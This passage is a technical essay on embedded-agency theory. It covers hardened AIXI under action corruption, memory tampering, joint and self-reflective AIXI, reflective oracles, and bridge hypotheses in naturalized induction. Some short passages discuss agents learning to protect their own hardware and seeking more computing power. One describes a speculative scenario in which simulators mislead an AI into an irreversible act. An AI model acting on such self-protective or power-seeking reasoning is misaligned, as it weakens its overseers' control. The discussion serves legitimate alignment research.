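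$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i},\, a_i,\, e_{<i})$$

This is like playing a video game while a friend in another room hacks in and sometimes changes your button presses. To you, the hacking is just another way the game behaves strangely.

Write $\mu^{\pi}$ for the probabilities of whole histories when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. The theorem is

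$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f \circ \pi_H}(a'_{1:t},\, e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t},\, e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that hardened AIXI receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in the real environment while something corrupts its actions. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives the same percepts in the extended environment, where nothing interferes with it. These probabilities are equal for every series of percepts, so the two agents have the same expected reward.

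We can check this for two shifts in room A that bring a gain of 10 and then a loss of 20. Hardened AIXI chooses right both times, and the probability that the corruption leaves the first choice unchanged and alters the second is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. In the extended environment, choosing right brings a gain with probability 0.7 and a loss with probability 0.3, so the probability of a gain followed by a loss is also 0.21.

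The proof starts with the joint probability of one series of percepts and one series of performed actions. This is the environment's part, $\mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t})$, times the probability of each performed action under the corrupted policy. Each of those action probabilities is a sum over possible choices, but hardened AIXI is certain to choose $a^*_i$, so only the term $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}, a^*_i, e_{<i})$ is left. Summing the joint probability over all series of performed actions gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with the recomputed actions as its input. Ordinary AIXI would choose those same actions in the extended environment, because its log always matches its choices there.

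The proof doesn't work for ordinary AIXI in the corrupted environment, because AIXI's choices depend on the actions it has performed. Different accidents lead it to different later choices, so no single series of choices can be the input to $\mu_f$.

If the environment and the corruption are both computable, the extended environment is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so the earlier guarantee about predictions applies to it. If adding the corruption to the program for the real environment takes 40 bits, the limit on AIXI's total excess surprise rises by about 40 bits, however long the agent runs.

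Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption, in the sense that it does as well as AIXI could, given the weights it starts with. It inherits AIXI's other faults, so it may stop exploring too early and would still use a delusion box.

Hardened AIXI can also exploit corruption. Suppose the radiation in room A swaps the two actions in both directions, 90% of the time. Choosing the wrong action then usually produces the right one, and the expected reward is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$, more than in room B. Hardened AIXI would learn to go to A and deliberately choose the wrong action. Wyeth says his later design, self-reflective AIXI, would not do this.

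The method discards information that the agent may need. If the robot works in the dark, its log of performed actions may be the only evidence of which switch it pressed, and hardened AIXI ignores that log. Wyeth's remedy is to include in each percept an image of the performed action clear enough to identify it, as if the agent could watch itself in a mirror. Only one series of performed actions then fits the percepts, so the sum on the left side of the theorem reduces to a single term.

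### From harmless tampering to the anvil

The earlier example of a button that rewrites AIXI's program shows how this bears on the anvil problem. Ordinary AIXI would press the button again after engineers repaired the program, because it would attribute its nine pulls of the black lever to its own poor choices. Hardened AIXI would work out that it had not chosen the black lever in those cycles. It would then learn from its history that, after it pressed the button, its choices stopped having any effect and it earned nothing. It would value the button at 2 and the red lever at 10, so it would not press the button again.

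The agent can learn this only because the engineers repaired it, since nothing was being recomputed while the altered program ran. Being crushed by an anvil can't be repaired, so the agent has to learn about the danger of anvils from less destructive damage.

Wyeth suggests that engineers could teach hardened AIXI to protect its processor before giving it powerful limbs. They would let it study the outside world, and they would also tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. Because the effects of tampering follow the laws of physics, a program that already simulates those laws needs few extra bits to describe how a current or a magnet changes the agent's actions. Such programs would gain weight as their predictions came true. They would also predict that crushing the processor permanently corrupts the agent's actions, perhaps ending all reward. Hardened AIXI would then have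 a strong reason not to drop the anvil, even though it can't believe that its choices depend on its processor, only that what happens to the processor decides whether those choices take effect.

This step is an informal argument that the theorem doesn't prove. The theorem covers what the agent does under a given pattern of corruption, while the anvil argument depends on how the agent generalizes from small disturbances to a fatal one. Rob's objection to Xia applies here too. A program that predicts "my actions go wrong when an engineer holds a tool near me" also fits the training and implies nothing about anvils. Wyeth relies on the physical explanation being simpler because it covers the tools, the magnets and the rest of the world with the same laws. That is plausible if the tampering is varied enough, but nobody has calculated the weights.

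The agent could also learn too much. The physics of its processor determines its actions whether or not anyone tampers with the processor, so the agent might come to believe that its choices never have any effect and that it only watches a machine act.

Wyeth expects the evidence to go against this belief. AIXI's actions are hard to predict from physics, partly because no program in its hypothesis class can fully simulate AIXI. But the agent knows its own choices exactly, because it computes them. Suppose a physical model does no better than chance at predicting which of two actions occurs at each step, while the rule "I do what I choose" is always right. Ten undisturbed steps raise the odds in favour of that rule by a factor of about 1,000. During tampering the rule fails, and a physical model does better. The agent should therefore learn when its choices are effective. This argument is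 also informal, and it assumes that some short program can distinguish tampering from normal operation.

### Corrupted memory

Hardened AIXI uses its present program to work out its past choices from its stored percepts. The theorem assumes that both the program and the stored percepts are intact. It covers corrupted outputs but not corrupted memory, although a particle that can flip a bit in an output can also flip one in memory.

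Suppose the robot has learned that a shift in A is worth 1, has worked one shift in B for a reward of 6, and has gone back to B. A particle then flips the sign of the stored reward from 6 to −6. When the robot recomputes its choices, it finds that it would have gone to A after a reward of −6, but its camera record shows that it went to B. It concludes that something overrode its choice, although it did choose B and only its memory of the reward is wrong.

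Orseau and Ring described the same check in 2012 but drew the opposite conclusion from a mismatch. In their model, the environment can rewrite the agent's memory but not its actions, so a stored action that the agent would not have taken proves that the memory was rewritten. In a real agent, either the memory or the actions could be tampered with, and a mismatch alone doesn't show which was.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) offer a third reading in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They use "extended environment" differently from Wyeth, to mean an environment that simulates the agent and reacts to what it would do in imaginary situations. Their "reality check" makes an agent compare the actions in its history with those it would have taken. If the two differ, the agent assumes the situation isn't real and repeats one fixed action from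 then on. In their model nothing alters the agent's actions, so this never happens on a genuine history. In the radiation robot, the first swap would make the agent repeat the fixed action forever.

Many changes to memory produce no mismatch. Orseau and Ring prove this with an environment that lets the agent's memory grow for, say, ten steps, deletes the last five, alters the last remaining observation, and then repeats the process. After 1,000 steps, the memory holds about 500 steps and the environment has tampered with it about 100 times. Yet every action in the memory is one the agent would have taken, because each action depends only on the entries before it.

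A reliable clock would reveal the missing time. But Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some environments could deceive a reward-maximising agent even if it had such a clock. The agent may stop exploring and become predictable. The environment can then compute what the agent would have done in a different past, and write that past into the agent's memory at the correct length. Encryption wouldn't generally help, since the agent can't encrypt its memory if the environment doesn't let it change what is stored there. Orseau and Ring expect a knowledge-seeking agent to do better, because its actions stay hard to predict.

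Recomputation also requires a deterministic policy, one that always chooses the same action for the same history, and this can be a handicap. In one of Orseau and Ring's environments, the agent has two possible actions, and the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. The environment gives a reward only if the agent's action differs from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent with the same memory always does the same thing, so it never gets the reward, while an agent that chooses at random gets it about half the time. Hardened AIXI couldn't choose at random unless it stored the results, because it couldn't recompute them, and the environment could overwrite the stored results too.

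### Real approximations

Nobody can build AIXI, and a real approximation would choose only roughly optimal actions. This causes a problem for recomputation when the agent's computing power changes. Suppose a chess program plays a weak move, and its owner then gives it a faster processor. When it recomputes the game, it finds a better move and wrongly concludes that something must have altered the one it played, when the only change was the faster processor.

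An agent that sees its earlier, weaker choices as corrupted may notice that there are fewer of them when it has more computing power. Wyeth considers the possibility that it could then conclude that more computing power protects it from interference. This would be an unwelcome side effect of a method for making agents guard their hardware. He has not been able to prove that any particular approximation would reason this way, because its answers may change erratically as it gets more time to compute.

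An approximation that behaved like hardened AIXI would also learn about its physical nature only from the effects of side channels on its performance. It could take apart a computer identical to its own and perhaps never consider that it might be running on one. Wyeth isn't certain that this limit is real, and can't think of a case where it would matter in practice. One possible case is a robot that has never been tampered with and sees an anvil crush another robot of the same model. A person in its place would step back, but hardened AIXI has so far seen all its choices take effect, so it has no evidence that its actions depend on a processor like the crushed robot's.

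## Does it help to predict actions and percepts by the same rule?

Hardened AIXI can learn that something interferes with its actions. But like ordinary AIXI, it takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts, so none of its hypotheses explains where the actions come from. A more direct way to weaken the Cartesian boundary is to have the agent predict the whole series $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$, treating its own actions as events in the world. A single program can then account for both actions and percepts, just as the same physics accounts for a robot's arm and the cup it knocks over.

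Wyeth recalls that when he began working with Hutter, he was convinced that this idea solved the problem brilliantly. He now thinks that, by itself, it makes a worse theory of intelligence than AIXI.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the simplest agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's distribution $\xi$ to the entire history of actions and percepts. If $h$ is the history so far, its prediction for the percept that follows action $a_t$ is

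$$\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does, by working out the best choice at every later step.

An AIXI hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts, while a joint AIXI hypothesis also gains weight by predicting actions. Suppose two joint hypotheses start with equal weight and have predicted the percepts equally well. Under one, the agent's actions are coin tosses, and under the other, the agent always presses left. After ten presses of the left button, the second has 1,024 times the weight of the first. If they disagree about the next percept, joint AIXI will favour the second's prediction, although the second gained its advantage only by predicting actions.

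This can be an advantage when the world contains a copy of the agent. In Emmy's prisoner's dilemma, each robot gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose Emmy assigns probability $c$ to the other robot running her program, and thinks that otherwise it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever she does. Suppose she also counts her own choice as evidence about the other robot's, which decision theorists call evidential reasoning. Then cooperating is worth $3c + 1.5(1-c)$ and defecting is worth $c + 3(1-c)$, so she should cooperate if $c$ is more than 3/7, or about 43%. If she counted only what her choice causes, she would always defect.

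### An environment that copies the agent

Joint prediction has a disadvantage even in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. AIXI learns this environment easily because "repeat the action" is a short program that is right every time. The probability AIXI assigns to the whole series of percepts therefore never falls below a fixed positive amount, whatever the agent does.

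Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that, for some infinite series of actions, joint AIXI's confidence that the next percept will be a copy falls below some fixed level, itself below 1, infinitely many times. The probability it assigns to the whole series of percepts is the product of its probabilities at each step, so it shrinks towards zero.

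In the joint model, the copying rule is only part of a hypothesis, because a complete hypothesis must also predict the actions. Any hypothesis that includes the rule loses weight when it predicts the actions badly. An adversary can therefore choose actions that favor hypotheses that predict actions well but percepts badly. For this to work, the adversary's sequence of actions can't be computable. If it were, a program could print the entire history of actions and copies, and Solomonoff's usual guarantee would apply. But joint AIXI's own actions are probably not computable either, so this requirement doesn't rule the problem out.

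A small change to the predictions restores some of the guarantee. Because Solomonoff's probabilities can add up to less than one, we can normalise them by dividing each by their total:

$$\hat\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t)}{\sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h\,a_t)}$$

Normalisation rescales the probabilities of the possible percepts so that they sum to 1. If there are two possible percepts with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, these become 5/6 and 1/6. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an agent that normalises its predictions learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

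Together, the two theorems show that only missing probability can keep joint AIXI's confidence down in the copying environment. If the normalised probability of the correct percept tends to 1, the probability of the wrong percept must tend to 0 even without normalising. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. On the adversary's series, joint AIXI keeps expecting that there may be no next percept, however often one arrives. Ordinary AIXI's estimate of this risk tends to zero for the actions it takes.

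The negative theorem shows that the usual proof of learning doesn't work for joint AIXI. It doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in practice, because the agent chooses its own actions and may never produce the adversary's series. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

The usual proof fails because joint AIXI, like AIXI, lies outside its own hypothesis class. If a theorist added the agent to the class, the agent would have new hypotheses and might choose differently, so the class would contain the old agent but not the new one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop when two agents each try to include the other in their hypothesis classes.

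Computer scientists study such problems with imaginary devices called oracles, which answer questions that no program can answer. An ordinary oracle might report whether a given program eventually halts. An agent using it could predict every ordinary program, but not programs that use the oracle, including itself. A stronger oracle would let the agent predict those programs too, but not programs that use the stronger oracle, which would again include the agent.

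In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to stop this regress with a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine $M$ prints 1 greater than $p$?", where $M$ may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

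The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always prints 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules then allow a random answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a consistent set of answers exists for all machines at once.

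An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two buttons. Let $L$ and $R$ be the expected rewards for pressing left and right, scaled between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(L-R)$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. If $L$ is 0.7 and $R$ is 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent presses left. If the buttons are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, in which case the agent presses a random button.

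This procedure is a machine that consults the oracle. If an agent's hypothesis class contains all such machines, the class includes the agent and environments that contain other agents like it. The agent then gives the true world some weight in its beliefs, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, and the guarantee on its predictions applies again.

Reflective AIXI is AIXI with this larger hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter think it may be underappreciated. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program could approximate the agent by making guesses that eventually settle. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

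Reflective AIXI also keeps its Cartesian boundary. It can consider a world that contains a copy of itself, but it still takes its own actions as given and plans as if nothing could interfere with them.

### Planning one action and predicting the rest

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own behaviour. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about the policy it is running. It chooses only its present action and predicts all the later ones.

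Wyeth combined this way of planning with a single joint mixture that uses a reflective oracle, and called the result self-reflective AIXI. Its rule is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i \geq t} \gamma_i\, r_i \;\Big|\; h\,a\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the average according to the joint mixture and the discount factors $\gamma_i$ give later rewards less weight. AIXI's formula has a "max" for every future step, but this one has only the choice of the present action.

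An agent that plans only a single action still counts all its later rewards. With experience, it can also effectively plan further ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that once the agent has learned to predict its own one-step planning, adding another step of planning to that prediction has the effect of planning two steps, and so on.

The radiation robot example shows the benefit of planning this way. Ordinary AIXI values a shift in room A at 10 and prefers it to room B, which always earns 6. Self-reflective AIXI predicts the same error rate in A as in the actions it has actually performed there, of which 70% were right and 30% wrong. It therefore values a shift in A at $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ and goes to B, as hardened AIXI does, but unlike hardened AIXI it doesn't need to recompute its past choices.

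Wyeth considers two kinds of interference. In a "noisy" situation, the agent has a small, uniform chance of performing a different action from the one it chose. The agent evaluates each action as if it were sure to perform that action, and choosing the best action also makes the agent most likely to perform it. In an "out-of-control" situation, the agent's choice makes no difference to what it does, so every choice is equally good.

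The agent can still learn to avoid losing control. Suppose it once pressed the button that rewrites its program, then pulled the black lever nine times uselessly, and engineers have since repaired it. It can learn from this history to expect the same result if it presses the button again. Like hardened AIXI, it would then avoid the button.

Self-reflective AIXI does less well than hardened AIXI when interference reverses its choices. When radiation swaps the two actions in room A 90% of the time, hardened AIXI earns 7 per shift by choosing the wrong action on purpose. In that room, self-reflective AIXI would choose the right action and earn $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 20 = -17$. It could learn to expect this and go to B, but it would earn only 6 there. Wyeth considers this reasonable, because he thinks a decision theory should tell us which action we want to perform if we have control.

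If the environment, the policy and the interference are all computable with the oracle's help, Wyeth guarantees that the agent's predictions become accurate for the histories it actually experiences, but not for actions it never performs. To cover those actions, he assumes that interference always gives every action at least some fixed chance of occurring, so the agent explores by accident.

### Whether one rule or two makes the difference

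Self-reflective AIXI avoids the robot's mistake, but not because it predicts actions and percepts by the same rule. Joint AIXI does too, but it would still return to room A, because it ignores its predictions of its own actions when it plans. It assumes it will be free to choose the best action at every step. Self-AIXI uses separate rules for actions and percepts, and would avoid the room. The table compares the agents after they have learned how each action turns out in room A.

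| Agent | How it predicts its own actions | How many actions it plans | Value it puts on a shift in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | It doesn't | All | 10 |
| Reflective AIXI | It doesn't | All | 10 |
| Joint AIXI | By the same rule as percepts | All | 10 |
| Self-AIXI | By a separate rule | One | 1 |
| Self-reflective AIXI | By the same rule as percepts | One | 1 |

Wyeth also shows that with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. Any joint law splits into a rule for the next action, given the history, and a rule for the next percept, given the history and the action. The oracle lets a machine carry out each rule separately, so both rules are among the hypotheses of an agent with separate mixtures. Such an agent can approximately learn that the same laws govern it and its world, and a joint agent can learn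 that different laws govern them.

The constant factor matters most when the agent has little experience. Suppose one agent's initial odds that its opponent is its copy are a thousand times lower than another agent's. Ten observations that are each twice as likely if the opponent is a copy as otherwise would make up the difference. But if the two robots play only once, Emmy has no such observations, so her decision depends on her initial odds.

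### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own future actions may predict that it will fail at something it could do. Wyeth credits the following example to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could swim across, but it could also choose to sink and drown.

Suppose staying is worth 5, reaching the other island 10, and drowning −100. AIXI plans both steps, jumping in and then swimming, so it values the plan at 10 and jumps. Self-reflective AIXI plans only the jump and predicts what it will do next. If it thinks it will swim with probability 0.9, jumping is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, so it stays. It would jump only if it were more than about 95% sure it would swim. Because it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum.

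Wyeth notes that a designer could make the agent trust itself by having it plan further ahead, but the agent could then no longer account for the chance that something might corrupt its later actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines agents that plan any chosen number of steps and predict their behaviour after that. An agent that plans two steps would jump, because it assumes that it controls the swimming too. But a robot that plans two steps, entering the room and then acting in it, will again value room A at 10. Planning further ahead therefore solves one problem but brings back the other, and the best number of steps depends on how reliable the agent's future actions are.

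Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust makes one-step planning nearly optimal. Let $\psi$ be a deterministic environment, $\pi_S$ the agent's policy, and $\psi^{\pi_S}$ the probabilities of the histories that the two produce together. His theorem states that for any shortfall in reward $\varepsilon$, there is a small $\delta$ such that if

$$\xi \geq (1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

then the agent's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The condition means that the agent gives a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the truth about both its environment and itself.

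Wyeth later added a note to the post calling the theorem "currently broken", and the note was still there in May 2026. The proof assumes that the agent values its options correctly, but the agent can undervalue actions it would not take. He suspects the theorem is false as stated, though it might hold with a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle.

The two-islands example shows how the theorem can fail. Suppose the agent gives 99% of the weight to a true hypothesis under which it stays on its island. When it considers jumping, it has to suppose that it jumps, which this hypothesis rules out, so only the remaining 1% counts. If most of that 1% belongs to a hypothesis under which it jumps and then sinks, jumping looks fatal. The agent therefore stays, as the true hypothesis predicted, and it would still stay if that hypothesis had 99.99% of the weight.

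The same thing could happen to an agent that reads its own program and works out what it will do. Self-reflective AIXI avoids Emmy's division of zero by zero because its mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability. But its evaluation of the action then depends on hypotheses it considers almost certainly false. Wyeth leaves open what such an agent would do.

Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI if its predictions of its own behaviour are not much worse after an unusual action than after a typical one. Wyeth objects that this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the agent must already know what it would do after an unusual action, much as you might know that you would swim if you jumped into water. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff mixtures don't satisfy the condition.

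The paper avoids the condition by letting the agent plan further ahead over time. If the number of steps it plans grows without limit and its calculation errors shrink to zero, its behaviour approaches the best possible according to its own beliefs. This doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, which concerns an agent that always plans a single step. Planning further ahead also removes the protection against interference, because the agent comes to assume that it controls all its future actions.

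An agent can act optimally according to its own beliefs and still do badly. The paper proves that for any fixed way of behaving, there are beliefs that make it look optimal and that the agent's experience never contradicts. For example, an agent that expects a catastrophe if it ever behaves differently will never test that belief. Agents with a Cartesian boundary have the same problem, so predicting one's own actions doesn't cause it, although doing so can add a new version of the problem, as in sink or swim.

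### Agents that resemble each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, develops joint prediction mainly for worlds with several agents. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The paper calls its agents embedded because they predict themselves as part of the universe.

The paper objects that a joint AIXI agent probably lies outside its own hypothesis class. If so, the agent's history may come from a universe that none of its hypotheses describes, even when the environment is computable. Wyeth and Hutter had made much the same point, and the paper acknowledges that they meant joint AIXI to illustrate a failure rather than to solve the problem.

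The paper fixes this in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device called the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about the predictions of a single universal mixture whose hypotheses can also query the inductor. The paper proves that such an inductor exists.

The two devices treat computations that never finish differently. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle must divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs but can do so in any way, so it can treat the probability of a 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The new inductor leaves the 0.2 out, as Solomonoff's distribution does. This comes with two restrictions that reflective oracles don't have: all agents that use the inductor must start with the same weights for their hypotheses, and they can plan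 only a limited number of steps.

The paper also gives a reason for an agent to take seriously the possibility that others resemble it. Shorter programs get more weight, and a universe with two similar agents can have a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Describing a second, unrelated agent might take another 1,000 bits, while an instruction to run the first program again might take only 20. The universe with the copy then starts with $2^{980}$ times the weight of the universe with that particular unrelated agent. The paper proves that under such weights, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

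Agents that reason this way can learn to cooperate with their copies in the prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory recommends defecting. For such cases, the paper defines new kinds of equilibrium in which each agent does the best it can while treating its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose.

An agent with a Cartesian boundary can behave the same way if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of agent are then mathematically equivalent, but the agent with the boundary cooperates because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other robot to cooperate. It also has less reason to give the copying hypothesis much weight, whereas a joint agent gets the weight from its general preference for short programs.

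None of this deals with side channels. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent has no well-defined inputs and outputs if copies of it exist, and the paper addresses this part of the problem. It explicitly sets aside the possibility that the environment modifies an agent's policy, and its theorems about behaviour assume that each agent performs the actions its policy selects.

The paper's tools could still represent some interference. A universe in which radiation swaps the robot's actions 30% of the time is an ordinary hypothesis in this theory, since a universe can generate actions by any rule. The paper's one-step planner with a reflective oracle follows the same rule as Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI, so it would also avoid room A. But the agent that plans without limit, like joint AIXI, ignores its predictions about itself, so it would go back in.

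Even the one-step planners need an accurate record of what has happened. If radiation altered the robot's stored history instead of its actions, the robot might remember 100 successful shifts in room A, predict that the next one would also succeed, and go back in.

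## What would a theory that starts from the physical world look like?

None of the AIXI variants described so far can plan for changes to their stored history, because their hypotheses don't include the memory that holds it. One alternative is to first describe the whole physical world, including that memory, and then say which part is the agent. Naturalized induction, space-time embedded intelligence and infra-Bayesian physicalism all take this approach.

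### Physical worlds and bridges

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and carries out the learner's computations. In the approach that Bensinger illustrates with Cai, the agent on the grid of tiles, every hypothesis has two parts. One part describes a physical world without mentioning what anyone sees. The other is a bridge hypothesis, which links states of that world to the agent's experiences and computations. A robot's hypothesis might describe every circuit in a building and include the bridge "I see red when this cell in the camera is charged, I remember what these memory cells hold, and I choose left when this wire carries a current."

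Write $w$ for a physical world and $b$ for a bridge. A natural way to write the probability of the percepts $e_{1:t}$ is

$$P(e_{1:t}) = \sum_{w}\sum_{b} P(w)\,P(b \mid w)\,P(e_{1:t} \mid w, b)$$

The agent can then learn about worlds and bridges together, since a wrong prediction may count against either.

AIXI's programs can contain something like a bridge, since some of them simulate a world and print a robot's camera readings. But AIXI's definition fixes how the agent receives percepts and makes choices, while a bridge hypothesis can make both depend on the state of the world. For example, it can predict that the agent will choose differently if its chip overheats, or that its experience will stop if an anvil crushes the chip. An influence that bypasses the senses is then an ordinary event in $w$, and $b$ gives its effect on the agent.

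AIXI would press the button that sends a current through its processor and rewrites its program. An agent that believes "this chip stores the rule I use to choose" can work out from physics what the current would do, so it pulls the red lever instead. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't have to press the button once and be repaired to learn what the current does.

An agent can test some bridges. If two bridges match its visual input to different cameras, it can rule one out by covering a camera. But whether it believes that an anvil dropped on it would end its experience depends on its prior probabilities, as AIXI's predictions about death do, and nobody knows how to choose those priors.

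### Soares's induction problem

Soares explains what is missing by first stating Solomonoff's problem exactly. An environment is a Turing machine $M$ that outputs one bit per turn. Before each turn, the predictor $A$ sees the earlier bits and gives a probability $A_t$ that the next bit, $M_t$, will be 1. With logarithms to base 2, its score in one environment is

$$S_M(A) = \sum_{t} \Big[M_t \log_2 A_t + (1-M_t)\log_2(1-A_t)\Big]$$

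Only one of the two terms counts in each turn, because $M_t$ is either 0 or 1. A predictor that gives 1 a probability of 0.8 scores −0.32 if the bit is 1 and −2.32 if it is 0. A perfect predictor scores 0. The overall score gives more weight to environments with short descriptions:

$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

where $\langle M \rangle$ is the length of $M$'s description in bits. The induction problem is to find the predictor with the highest $SI$, and Solomonoff's method is its idealised solution.

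Stating the problem requires deciding which environments count, how to score a predictor in each, and how much weight to give each environment. Soares considers all three questions open when the predictor is part of its environment.

Testing an algorithm in every computable environment would be odd, because almost none of them contains it. We could restrict the test to environments that contain it, but researchers have found it hard to define what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set of test environments also has to include the real world. Known physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physics once seemed Newtonian. An agent meant to outdo its programmers at science shouldn't depend on their physics being right.

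Scoring the agent is also harder, because it can change what it has to predict. Soares asks whether an agent should score better for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict. If only accuracy counts, an agent could score well by covering its camera and predicting darkness.

Choosing the weights is a problem even if we settle on a set of physical worlds. We could give a world with short laws more weight than one with long laws. But a hypothesis also needs a bridge, and it is unclear how to measure a bridge's simplicity.

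### What a bridge costs

Suppose we give each bridge a weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is its length in bits. Kosoy and Appel (2021) point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that $n$ is likely to be large. The laws of physics may be short, but they are about things like quantum fields, and a rule that translates the state of those fields into the pixels of one particular camera is probably longer than the laws themselves. We preferred simple hypotheses because nature is simple, but if the bridge is longer than the laws, that preference has little to do with the simplicity of nature.

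A defender can reply that the penalty for needing a bridge has a fixed limit. A bridge of 1,000 bits adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total excess surprise of a Solomonoff predictor, however long it runs. Kosoy and Appel answer that the penalty can be far larger for practical learners. In one of their examples, a game gives the agent a reward only if it enters the right password. Each extra digit adds about 3.3 bits to the description of the game but multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten.

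They also doubt that length measures what we care about. Picking out a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as picking out a computer, so an agent that weights hypotheses by length starts out thinking it is about as likely to be the dust as the computer. Length also causes trouble when someone throws a towel over the camera. "All pixels are black" is a short description in terms of percepts, so an agent like AIXI gives real weight to the hypothesis that physics changes when all the pixels go black. If the agent has to describe the world first, that hypothesis becomes very long, because nothing in physics singles out one camera. But a short bridge can still specify that the agent's experience moves to a different camera when all the pixels go black.

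Short bridges could be a security risk. In the interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes a hypothetical civilisation that simulates an AI's surroundings and writes the AI's percepts somewhere easy to describe. The simulation then needs a much shorter bridge than the real world does. If this saves 100 bits, the simulation's weight relative to the real world rises by a factor of $2^{100}$, and the AI may become convinced that it is in the simulation. At a crucial moment, the simulators could then mislead it into doing something irreversible that benefits them. The scenario is speculative, but it depends only on the weights, and an agent would find it hard to rule out by observation.

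### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence needs no bridges, because it doesn't ask what the agent experiences. Orseau and Ring start with a formula for the value of a dualistic policy $\pi$ after a history $h$:

$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid h a)\,\Big[\gamma_t\, u(hao) + V(\pi, hao)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probabilities of observations, $u$ is the utility of a history, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The policy chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the expression in brackets is the current utility plus the value of what follows. Orseau and Ring then remove the boundary between agent and environment in stages.

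1. They let the agent rewrite itself. At each step it outputs an action and the program it will use next, within fixed limits on time and memory.
2. They move the agent's program and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, $\pi'_t$, and the environment returns the one that will actually run, $\pi_{t+1}$. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary, because the environment can read whatever it likes from the agent's memory and write whatever it likes there.
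3. They take away the agent's separate computer. Until now the agent itself worked out its proposal, with probability $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$. They replace this with a probability given by the environment, so the environment both computes the proposal and decides what becomes of it.

The last two operations can be merged into one, which leaves

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

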